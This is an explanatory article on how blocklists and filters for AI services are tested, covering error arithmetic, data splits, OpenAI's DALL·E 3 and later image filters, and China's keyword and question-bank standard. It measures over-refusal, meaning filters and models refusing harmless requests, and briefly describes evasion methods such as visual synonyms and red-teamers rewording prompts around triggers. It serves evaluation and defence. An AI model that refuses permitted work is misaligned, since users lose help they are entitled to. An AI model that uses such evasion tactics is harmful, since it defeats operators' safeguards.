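# How blocklists for AI models are tested against new users and adaptive attackers

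## What a blocklist does and how one is tested

A blocklist is a list, maintained by the operator of an AI service, of words, patterns or described categories that the service should not handle. Software checks each request against the list before passing it to the AI model, often checks the model's answer too, and blocks or reroutes anything that matches. Chatbots, image generators and the cloud platforms that rent models to companies for use in their own products all use such lists. Email and web-forum software screened messages for forbidden words decades ago, long before these models existed.

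"Filter" is the wider term for any component that decides whether a request or an answer passes, whether it uses a word list or a trained model. A list may take an afternoon to write, but finding out how it affects a large population of users takes much longer, because one careless entry can block thousands of people who meant no harm, while many who did mean harm use wording that isn't on the list. A test has to measure both failures, preferably before the filter can block anyone.

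### One request through the filter

Suppose an operator puts the phrase "kill a" on a blocklist to catch requests for help with violence, and a programmer types "How do I KILL a process that won't quit?" The software first normalises the text so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. It changes capitals to lowercase, collapses extra spaces and converts variant encodings of a character to one standard form. It then searches the result for every entry on the list and finds "kill a". Depending on how the operator has configured the filter, the service may refuse the request, send it to a less capable model (a fallback), or log the match and answer as usual. Refusing would be a mistake here, because the programmer is asking how to stop a piece of software.

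*How to use block lists in Microsoft Foundry models* describes a working version for customers of Microsoft's cloud platform. A customer creates a list of up to 10,000 terms, marks each one as an exact match or a regular expression (a pattern that can match many different strings), and applies the list to either users' prompts or the model's answers. A prompt that matches returns an error. An answer that matches is cut off at that point, with a note that a list entry matched. The default error message for a blocked prompt includes the advice to "modify your prompt and retry", which is sensible for a programmer, but an attacker can follow it just as easily.

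### From exact words to written rules

Anyone can read an exact word list. When it blocks something, the operator can find the entry responsible and delete it, and a new term on Microsoft's platform takes effect in about five minutes. But an exact list ignores context and misses any spelling that nobody thought to include. Regular expressions catch some of these spellings, since a single one can match hundreds of variants, but the broader the pattern, the harder it is to predict which harmless sentences it will also match.

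A classifier is a trained model that scores a whole request or answer for harm and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. It can recognise a harmful request that contains no forbidden word, and it can let the request about the stuck process through. Microsoft runs prompts and answers on its Azure OpenAI service through an ensemble of such models, and its guide recommends word lists only for terms specific to a customer's use. A classifier's decisions are harder for the operator to explain than a blocklist's, because there is no matching entry to point to. Fixing one bad decision may also mean retraining the model or moving a threshold that affects every other decision.

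Developers can train classifiers on written category rules to recover some of that legibility. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the version built at the AI company Anthropic. The team writes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that name both restricted and permitted content. In the chemical-weapons example, acquiring restricted chemicals is restricted and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted. A language model then writes synthetic requests and answers of both kinds, and further steps translate and paraphrase them to add variety. The team uses the resulting data to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier updates its score with each new fragment of text and stops the answer once the score crosses the threshold. To cover a new danger, the team edits the rules and generates new training data.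 Sharma and colleagues regard the rules on permitted content as essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests, and a plain word list usually has no equivalent.

A trained classifier can still make the same mistakes as a word list. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), researchers ran their best trained model on new Facebook posts and asked people who knew the local context to check its decisions. The model had flagged harmless posts that contained terms typical of hate speech and missed hateful posts that lacked those terms.

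### Counting the errors

A filter can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful request that it lets through, and a false positive is a harmless request that it flags. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful.

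Take a service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. (The figures are invented for illustration.) One day then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless requests (999,900) | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

Precision comes to 90 out of roughly 5,090, or 1.8%. A reviewer working through the flagged pile would read more than fifty harmless requests for each harmful one. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

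$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

and when $b$ is tiny the second term in the denominator swamps the first. To bring precision up to one half at the same recall, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.009%, or one harmless request in 11,000.

Overall accuracy hides all this. The filter in the example is right 99.5% of the time, but a filter that blocked nothing would be right 99.99% of the time. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests is also misleading, because the same filter would show a precision above 99% on it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with artificial data containing one attack for every 100 harmless items. The usual plot of recall against false-positive rate looks excellent, but it doesn't show precision, which is low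 enough to make the detector impractical for many security uses.

Whether 1.8% is tolerable depends on what a flag does. If a flag only sends the request to a weaker model, 5,000 mistakes a day may be a modest nuisance, but they would be indefensible if each one closed an account.

Very low false-positive rates are also hard to demonstrate. If a filter flags none of $n$ harmless requests, its true false-positive rate $p$ could still be above zero. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$, which equals 5% when $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the error rate after $n$ trials with no errors. A clean run of 3,000 harmless requests therefore gives an upper bound of 0.1%, which in the example would still mean 1,000 wrongly flagged requests a day. Showing that the rate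 is below the 0.009% worked out above would take a clean run of about 33,000 requests.

Misses are harder to measure than false alarms because harmful examples are scarce. If a filter catches all 300 attacks in a test, it may still miss as many as 1% of similar attacks, according to the rule of three. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, staff would have to label about three million random requests to find those 300 attacks. Most testers collect attacks from elsewhere instead, which undermines the estimate because the rule assumes that the trials are independent and drawn at random from the attacks the filter will face.

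### Held-out traffic, and how to split it

Held-out traffic comes closest to that population. It consists of real requests that the operator uses only to test a filter, not to build or tune it. Arp and colleagues advise setting the test data aside early, storing it separately until the final evaluation, and choosing thresholds on a different portion of the data. They reviewed 30 papers on machine learning from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in each, which suggests that the advice is hard to follow. It also applies to word lists. The people who write the entries have usually read logged requests, and if they test the list on the same logs, it will catch what they have already read.

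Providers publish very little about how they validate literal word lists. Microsoft's guide gives no error rates and no procedure for measuring false positives. Its only testing advice is to wait five minutes for a new term to take effect and then try it. The measurements below are all of trained classifiers, mostly on public datasets, because privacy restrictions prevent outside researchers from accessing providers' traffic. The arithmetic in the previous section applies to any filter, but the other findings apply only partly to word lists.

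Holding out test data at random goes wrong whenever the same item appears many times, because copies can land in both the training and test sets. Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, re-examined a hate-speech classifier whose developers had tripled every hateful tweet to balance their data, then split the data into training and test sets. In their hypothetical example with a 15% test set, any given hateful tweet would have a 38% chance of appearing in both sets (1 − 0.85³ − 0.15³). When Arango and colleagues tripled the tweets after splitting instead, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, fell from 94.5 to 79.6.

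Real attack traffic naturally contains copies because people share the prompts that work. In the dataset from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks (attempts to get harmful content past a model's safeguards) come from 76 templates. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets would put most of the popular templates in both.

Splitting by time removes some of this and better matches the operator's situation of building a filter now and using it later. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their 2023 data and ran it unchanged on the next nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining every week on the detector's own labels kept misses at about 0.3% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the drift was gradual enough for weekly retraining to keep up. These results are limited because the researchers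 simulated the daily mix of many of the attacks from votes on a jailbreak-sharing website and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The attacks changed anyway, apparently because model providers kept training their models against the old ones. Attackers who were probing the detector itself would probably have raised its miss rate faster.

Splitting the data by user matters most when a few people produce most of the harm. In the Twitter dataset that Arango and colleagues studied, two accounts had written 65% of the hateful tweets. The researchers calculated that a program that only recognised those two accounts would score 87% F1. They then divided the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. Two leading classifiers that had seemed to nearly solve the task now caught only 15.4% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

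The harmless users in a test should also be different from those whose requests were used to build the blocklist. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for how models handle shifts in data, includes a task on Amazon reviews in which no reviewer appears in both the training and test sets. It reports accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile as well as the average. The equivalent for a blocklist would be the false-positive rate among the users it wrongly flags most often. A filter that flags 0.5% of harmless requests overall may flag a far larger share of a toxicologist's harmless requests.

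Operators seldom know which attacker sent what, so researchers usually hold out whole sources of attacks as a stand-in for new attackers. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, assembled 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of a language model. With ordinary train-test splits, the probability that the classifier scored a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt (its AUC) was 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the classifier misranked such pairs about 22 times as often.

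The gap arose because several of the datasets contained only attacks and several only harmless text, so the classifier could do well by learning what each source looks like. A separate model that Fomin trained to guess the source was right 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies did not close the gap. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) also tests on unseen sources, comparing a random split with one in which five attack sources appear only in the test. A word list cannot learn formatting in this way, so the size of Fomin's gap is weak evidence about how a word list would perform. But a list compiled from the slang of a single forum could also do worse on text from elsewhere.

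An unrepresentative collection stays unrepresentative however it is split. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate-speech detectors on randomly drawn posts from one day on Twitter. It found that academic test sets largely overestimate performance on real posts, and that real performance was very low, especially in non-European languages. Random samples contain few of the awkward cases that a word list is most likely to get wrong, so testers add those deliberately. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), on detectors of prompt injection (commands planted in text that a model will read), uses a set of harmless prompts containing words that typically trigger such detectors. This seems the most directly useful of the tests described here for someone with a word list, and it requires no access to private traffic.

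### Audit mode and the adaptive attacker

An operator can also test a filter on live traffic by running it in audit mode, where it records its decisions but blocks nothing. This is also called log-only mode or shadow deployment, the term Anthropic uses for its classifiers. Enforcement is the later stage, when the decisions take effect on users. Audit mode is useful because harmful requests arrive at their true base rate and false positives don't affect users. In the worked example, staff who read a random 500 of the day's 5,090 flagged requests would expect to find about nine harmful ones, and would know within an afternoon that the filter was not ready for enforcement. The log is much less informative about misses. The ten harmful requests that the filter missed are among nearly 995,000 others, roughly one in 100,000, so estimating their number requires different sampling methods.

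Neither held-out traffic nor an audit log includes requests written in response to the filter. An adaptive attacker designs requests after learning how a filter works or by watching what it blocks. The idea comes from work on fooling image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) set a strict standard in which the defenders settle every detail of the defence before the attack, and the attacker may use any knowledge of it that the stated assumptions allow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences and defeated six completely and one in part.

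They also pointed out that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that none exists. If the defender changes the defence after the test, a new adaptive attack has to take the change into account. Read literally, this requires a new test for every entry added to a blocklist, which I doubt any operator attempts.

Fomin treats the shift between datasets and the adaptive attacker as separate problems that need separate tests. For blocklists, both limit what a test on past traffic can show. A held-out sample, however carefully split, comes only from people who have already used the service. New customers may have professions, languages or senses of humour that the sample doesn't include, even if they aren't trying to evade the filter. Deployment also changes what attackers send. The people behind the 90 harmful requests that the filter flagged on a day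 in audit mode had no reason to avoid the words on its list. Once the filter starts refusing such requests, some people will give up and others will reword, and earlier logs can't show the proportion who will do each.

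## OpenAI's name blocklist for DALL·E 3

Companies rarely publish how they revised a blocklist after watching people use a product. OpenAI did so in October 2023, when it was adding the image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. Its safety report on the model, the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, covers a trial with a small group of early users, the changes OpenAI then made to its filters, and two tests of the outcome.

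The most important blocklist in the trial contained the names of public figures. OpenAI wanted to prevent fake pictures of them because such pictures can spread misinformation and the people shown have not consented. It also planned a list of living artists, because users could imitate an artist's style by typing the artist's name.

### The layers around the list

Users of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT typed a request to ChatGPT, which wrote a more detailed prompt and passed it to the image model. This gave OpenAI several places to intervene. ChatGPT could refuse a request, and its written instructions, which The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reproduces, ruled out images of politicians and other public figures. A classifier scored the messages between the user and ChatGPT, and the blocklists searched text for forbidden terms. ChatGPT also removed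 names when it rewrote prompts. For example, it replaced LeBron James with "a professional basketball player" in a request to show him as a jockey. Image classifiers then checked the finished picture and could withhold it.

OpenAI does not say whether the blocklists checked the user's original prompt or ChatGPT's rewritten version. If they checked the rewritten version, ChatGPT would already have removed most names, and the blocklists would have caught only those it missed.

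Early testers got past the text checks with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, harmless words that lead the model to draw something a filter would block by name. OpenAI concluded that it needed several layers of checks, because a classifier that examines the finished picture can catch a violation however the prompt was worded.

Conversely, OpenAI found that a suspicious prompt can produce a harmless picture. To train a classifier for sexual imagery, it first labelled each image by whether a text filter had flagged the prompt. Many of these labels were wrong. After OpenAI cleaned them with a Microsoft image-analysis service, the classifier's recall on images from the early trial rose from 83.0% to 89.8%, and its false-positive rate on another test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. OpenAI gives no comparable figures for the blocklists.

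### What the alpha trial found

OpenAI gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to small numbers of alpha users (people who try a product before its release) in ChatGPT and trusted users on the chat platform Discord. It then analysed more than 100,000 requests from the alpha trial and found that public figures appeared in slightly under 2.6% of the images, or about 3,500.

Some of those images came from prompts that named nobody. For example, a request for "a famous pop-star" could produce a recognisable singer. A list of names cannot block such prompts. OpenAI does not report how many of the 3,500 images arose this way, so it is unclear how many a perfect name list would have prevented.

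OpenAI responded by adding more public figures to the blocklist, having ChatGPT refuse more requests, and building an output classifier to find and remove pictures of public figures. Only the classifier could reliably catch public figures whom the prompt didn't name. OpenAI does not disclose how many names it added or how famous someone had to be to be listed.

The early version served a similar purpose to audit mode, because ordinary use exposed a fault that the people compiling a list of names could easily have overlooked. Unlike audit mode, it already had some working filters, and users received the images that passed.

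### Two tests of 500 prompts

For the first test, OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 prompts asking for images of public figures and ran them through the full system. A classifier picked out the images that contained faces, a version of GPT-4 that could analyse images identified the faces, and people reviewed the results. None of the images from the launch version contained a public figure.

By the rule of three, zero failures in 500 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. That bound applies only to prompts like those GPT-4 wrote, which were the easiest kind for a name list to catch because they were explicit requests for public figures.

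The early version produced public figures in only 2.5% of images on the same test, so the measured improvement is about a dozen images. If both versions had been equally likely to fail, the chance that all twelve failures would come from the earlier one is about 1 in 4,000, so the improvement was probably real. The low starting rate is odd, though, because OpenAI also writes that the early version could reliably generate public figures on request. Perhaps the older filters and the rewriting were already stopping nearly all such requests. The labelling may also have missed some faces. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, powered the ChatGPT component that refused or rewrote them, and identified the faces afterwards, so every stage could have missed politicians it had little information about.

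The second test used 500 prompts from the alpha trial that OpenAI had already found likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% of them (three or four prompts) produced a public figure in the test. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and what OpenAI calls the image generation component refused 29.0%. The remaining 36.5% or so produced images without a public figure.

These figures do not isolate the blocklist's contribution. OpenAI cites the output classifier as one example of the image generation component's safeguards, while The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* equates the classifier with those safeguards. The blocklist may account for some of the 29.0%, some of ChatGPT's 33.8%, or almost nothing. Rerunning the same prompts with the list switched off would have shown how much it contributed, but OpenAI reports no such run.

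The second set was more realistic than the first, but OpenAI had used data from the same trial to decide what to fix, so the 0.7% failure rate probably understates the rate for comparable prompts from new users. Even without that problem, three or four failures in 500 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. OpenAI also gives no result for the early version on these prompts, so the test can't show how much the changes helped.

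The test also did not measure false positives. OpenAI describes the alpha prompts as less explicit than the synthetic ones because they came from real use. Some of the people who wrote them may not have wanted a public figure, and refusing them would have been a mistake. The test counted only public figures in the output, so wrong refusals scored the same as correct ones.

### Whether the testers resembled the public

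OpenAI does not disclose how many people sent the requests in the alpha trial, which makes the number of requests less informative. A thousand requests from one illustrator would mostly reflect that illustrator's habits. People chosen for early access may also behave better than the public, perhaps to keep that access.

OpenAI compiled the lists partly from its experience with the previous model, DALL·E 2, which also began with selected users. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that early users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags and closed the accounts responsible. OpenAI had asked these users not to share photorealistic images with faces, so they are a poor guide to how often the public would want pictures of politicians.

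OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the November 2024 US election. A test with no failures in 500 prompts cannot rule out a failure rate of 0.6%, and at that rate 250,000 such requests would have produced 1,500 pictures in a month. The count of rejections doesn't show how many requests succeeded. Walz's inclusion suggests how quickly a name list can go out of date, since he was governor of Minnesota and not on a national ticket when OpenAI tested its list in 2023.

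In an outside test, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, turned 200 news headlines about eight politicians into 400 prompts, each naming a politician. They sent all 400 to DALL·E 3 every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024. OpenAI's system blocked only 17.04% of the 7,200 requests and rewrote the others. After rewriting, just 1% of the prompts still contained a politician's name, mostly because the system had turned "Vance" into a first name.

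A list that blocked every prompt with a politician's name would have stopped all 7,200 requests. Rewriting the prompts evidently provided most of the protection, at least in the programming interface (API) that Greene and colleagues used, where OpenAI's safeguards differed in some respects from those in ChatGPT. The same prompt often passed one week and failed the next, and only one of the 400 prompts failed every time. A fixed list applied to the user's own words gives the same result each time, so most of these blocks probably came from classifiers or from checks on the rewritten text, which could change between attempts.

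### Blocklists in OpenAI's later systems

OpenAI kept text blocklists when it released the video generator Sora in December 2024. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) includes feedback from more than 500,000 requests by just over 300 early users, or about 1,700 each. OpenAI also hired outside red-teamers, who worked out over many attempts which words triggered the safeguards and then tried other wording. This testing was closer to an adaptive attack than either set of 500 prompts for DALL·E 3. OpenAI used the results to adjust its lists and classifier thresholds, but published no error rate for the lists.

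The rule on public figures changed in March 2025, when OpenAI built image generation into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) explains that the company no longer had a general block on images of adult public figures, though it still tried to block sexual, hateful and other prohibited images of them. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. Jang (2025), writing as OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company did not want to decide who was important enough to protect. An opt-out list avoids that decision, but it protects only people who know about it and ask. The addendum contains no test of how well the opt-outs worked and doesn't mention word lists.

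It does include the over-blocking figures that were missing in 2023. OpenAI tested the system on prompts from human red-teamers, model-generated prompts and text prompts meant to reflect real use. The table converts the scores from these tests into error rates, first with only the prompt and image filters, then with ChatGPT's own refusals added.

| Source of prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chat refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with chat refusals |
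|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated by a model | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red-teamers' prompts, the extra layer reduced unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 8.5 points. On the prompts meant to reflect real use, it made little difference to either. The complete system's over-refusal rate was 14.4% on the first set and 0.7% on the second, a difference due entirely to the choice of prompts. The lower figure is probably closer to what most new users would experience, although over-refusal reached 20.5% on the red-teamers' prompts about violent, abusive or hateful imagery.

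OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (September 2025) also includes blocklists among the filters that OpenAI adjusted after red-teaming. Sora 2 was stricter than GPT-4o about real people. It did not generate videos of public figures from text, and it blocked videos of other real people unless they had consented through an app feature. Over-refusal ranged from 0.9% for extremism and hate to 5.4% for self-harm, the category in which the system also caught the largest share of unsafe content (99.7%). But these figures come from checks on the finished video and its captions and sound, so they don't measure the errors of a list applied to prompts. OpenAI has since withdrawn the Sora product, according to a notice dated April 2026 on its *Sora is here* (2024) page.

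OpenAI's reports on its 2026 image generators describe trained models at every layer and mention no blocklists. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) gives the kind of breakdown by layer that would have clarified the DALL·E 3 tests. In the standard mode, 3,112 adversarial prompts produced 685 images that an automated grader judged to break the rules. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of them, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. In a second mode, where the model reasons before drawing, the prompt check would have caught only 47.8% of the violating images. That mode had already turned most adversarial requests into safe pictures, and the remaining violations may have come from more innocent-looking prompts.

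OpenAI released Images 2.5, the successor to Images 2.0, in September. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 1.09% of adversarial prompts led to an unsafe image that the filters would have let through, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. The difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cautions that the results apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Neither 2026 report gives an over-blocking rate. OpenAI wrote the prompts in both tests to provoke violations, so neither test measures how often the filters refuse harmless requests.

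## China's required keyword library and test questions

China's national standard for generative AI sets a minimum size for the keyword library and numerical limits on misses and false positives. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it in April 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology*. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Several state research institutes helped draft it, as did Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which include companies tested under the standard.

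The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks it as a recommended standard. In a guide to four Chinese AI standards from 2025, Tech Jacks Solutions classes only the one on labelling AI-generated content as mandatory. The recommendation matters because of filing, in which a provider registers a public service with the authorities. Filing is among the uses listed in the standard's introduction, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Most generative models in China need approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before public release, according to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal article quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*.

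The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Eight come under "socialist core values", which covers both political offences, such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming the national image, and terrorism, violence, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial, including infringement of intellectual property. Seven concern the rights of other people, such as endangering their physical or mental health or invading their privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

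### The library and the three question banks

Providers must use keywords, classifiers and other means to screen what users type. Appendix B of the 2025 standard describes how to build a keyword library and three banks of test questions.

| | Minimum size | Minimum per category | Update at least | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 | 200 for each "core values" risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly | None | None |
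| Risk questions | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly | 1,000 for people to grade, 1,000 for software | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Must-refuse questions | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Must-answer questions | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | Monthly | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The category minimums add up to 2,500 of the required 10,000 keywords, so a provider can choose how to distribute the other 7,500. A provider needs no keywords for 14 of the risks, including danger to physical health. The longest list that Microsoft's platform accepts is also 10,000 keywords.

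The keyword library has no pass mark. The assessment steps in Appendix B include checking that a provider has documented how it screens input, but not counting the keywords or measuring how many harmful requests the library catches and how many harmless ones it flags. The question banks don't measure this either. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing, so on a literal reading the 90% mark applies to the model without its filters.

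Providers can also use the library to grade answers, because the software that checks one of the two samples of 1,000 answers may use keywords. A provider that uses the same list for blocking and grading will miss the same rewordings both times, and only the sample that people grade protects against this.

All the pass marks are averages, so a model can pass while failing every question in one category. A bank of 2,000 risk questions may include as few as 140 (7%) on the seven risks to other people's rights. A model could give a harmful answer to all 140, including those about physical danger, and still score 93%. A model that answered all 20 must-refuse questions about promoting terrorism would still refuse 96% of a 500-question bank if it refused everything else.

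### Separate marks for misses and false positives

The must-refuse bank measures misses, and the must-answer bank measures false positives. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the must-refuse bank and zero on the must-answer bank. A single accuracy figure for both banks would not show which kind of error a model makes.

The must-answer questions cover 13 subjects, which deliberately include sensitive ones such as China's political system, ethnicity, history and "heroic martyrs", so a blocklist that caught every mention of a political leader would probably fail the test. The provider of a specialised service, such as a medical chatbot, may leave unrelated subjects out of its must-answer bank, but it then has to cover them in its must-refuse bank. A medical chatbot could therefore have to refuse a question about Chinese geography that a general chatbot must answer.

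A 5% limit would be very loose for ordinary traffic. In the hypothetical service with 999,900 harmless requests a day, it would allow about 50,000 wrong refusals. A service that barely passed the test would probably wrongly refuse far fewer, because most people's requests don't come near the 13 subjects. The standard sets no separate limit for everyday requests.

It doesn't define a refusal, either. A stock reply that repeats the official position could count as an answer if it contains none of the 31 risks. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test that put the same questions to three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese. Answers to questions about the legitimacy of the one-party state repeated the government's authorised rhetoric verbatim. A count of refusals would not include such replies.

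### What changed from the 2024 document

The sizes, sample minimums and pass marks predate the 2025 standard, having appeared in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), issued by TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards. That document already linked the assessment to filing. A provider could carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, had to sign an in-house report. The 2025 standard has no signature rule.

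In TC260-003, most of the minimum sizes were recommendations, and missing one did not affect the overall result, but the 95% and 5% refusal marks were requirements in the main text. The 2025 standard puts both the sizes and the refusal marks in an appendix labelled "for reference". Of the pass marks in the table, only the 90% mark for risk questions also appears in the main text. For refusals, the main text has only a general rule to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

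Under TC260-003, the assessor gave a separate verdict on the keyword library provisions. The 2025 assessment steps omit this verdict. TC260-003 also required separate samples of 1,000 answers for grading by keywords and by classifiers, whereas the 2025 version allows a single technical check. However, the question banks must now cover every language and medium that a service supports, so a service that also supports other languages or media can no longer test only its Chinese text.

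TC260-003 required providers to take measures such as suspending users after three illegal or "unhealthy" inputs in a row or five in a day. With a crude word list, a historian whose questions kept matching it might have lost access within minutes. Under the 2025 standard, providers choose the threshold and announce it to users.

In the introduction to its translation of *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and rapid model releases in China.

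### How often a service below the mark would pass

Take the must-refuse mark. With the minimum sample of 300, a model passes if it answers no more than 15 questions. Suppose that its true refusal rate across a very large bank is $p$. The number of questions it wrongly answers then follows a binomial distribution, and its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=0}^{15} \binom{300}{k} (1-p)^k\, p^{300-k}$$

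| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 96% | about 85% |
| 95% | about 57% |
| 94% | about 28% |
| 93% | about 10% |
| 92% | about 3% |

A model that scores 94%, one percentage point below the pass mark, passes more than a quarter of the time, and a model at 96% fails about 15% of the time. A sample of 3,000 would cut the weaker model's chance of passing to about 1%. The standard allows larger samples, but a provider just below the mark has no reason to choose one. The standard also doesn't limit repeat attempts. With three fresh samples, the model at 94% would pass at least once about 63% of the time.

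The odds of passing are different for the smallest permitted bank, which has 500 questions, because a 300-question test uses 60% of them. A model that refused 94% of the 500 would pass about one time in six. Testing this much of the bank measures performance on it more precisely, but does not cover harmful questions that the bank's writers failed to think of.

### Who writes the questions

The 2025 standard doesn't require test questions to come from real user traffic or to be hidden from the provider. Its examples of acceptable safety measures include using a bank of risk questions to optimise the model and then testing it again. A careful provider could set aside different questions for the second test, as Arp and colleagues would advise, but the standard doesn't require this.

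China's requirements barely cover rewording by attackers. Providers must monitor inputs for adversarial attacks, and the assessor checks their documents and logs. But no one has to try reworded versions of the must-refuse questions, let alone adapt the wording to what the filter blocks.

Fixed minimums still have advantages. An inspector can count the questions, check when the provider last updated them and repeat a test on a new sample without reading private conversations. A small company with no safety team gets a concrete starting point. The ceiling on refusals discourages providers from blocking whole subjects to avoid trouble with the regulator. Weekly keyword updates are also sensible. Weekly retraining was enough for Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector to keep up with new attacks, though a classifier, unlike a word list, can generalise from new examples.

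A provider that writes the questions, trains on them and grades the answers can pass without improving much on anything else. Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on Chinese agencies that work like test-preparation services, helping companies train chatbots to pass the government's checks. Such coaching may make a chatbot safer on the listed subjects, but it also makes a pass less informative about how the chatbot handles questions outside the test bank.

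Testing by officials may supply some of the missing independence. 80 Level's *China to Restrict AI Chatbots If They Aren't Socialist Enough* relays a 2024 Financial Times report that the regulator put its own questions to models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. Language Log quotes a Wall Street Journal article reporting that companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model will decline. Those figures are at least ten times the published minimums. Both accounts predate the 2025 standard, so they are weak evidence of how officials apply it now.

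A pass is therefore decent evidence that a provider has prepared for the listed risks, but it shows little about how the model handles wording the provider did not anticipate. An outside body could partly fix this by writing a second question bank and keeping it from developers. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) tested Chinese models on its researchers' own risky questions, and the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, refused only 69.98%, about 25 points below the official mark. The models are now old, and the researchers may have judged different questions unacceptable than a regulator would, so the gap does not measure how much models are tuned to the required test.

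### How Chinese services filter in practice

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 use questions other than those in the standard's banks, and most can't distinguish refusals caused by a word list from refusals caused by a model's own training. The clearest evidence of a filter outside the model comes from Spörer (2026), *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, which gave 20 models questions about companies' annual reports, together with extracts from each report. The eight models from Chinese providers refused 18 of 23,736 requests (0.08%), and the other 12 refused none.

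Fifteen of the 18 refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which all rejected the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. GLM 5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rejected questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The questions themselves were about matters such as revenue growth.

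Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused another 20 questions when Spörer used Moonshot's own API, then answered all 20 when he sent them through another company's proxy. A tester who used only the proxy would have missed Moonshot's filter. Six of the 20 questions concerned Nintendo, and Spörer found nothing politically sensitive in the company's report. The triggers resemble matches on a word list, though a classifier could have produced the same errors. The overall refusal rate of 0.08% is far below the standard's 5% ceiling, but an analyst who covers Kweichow Moutai could find DeepSeek useless for part of the job.

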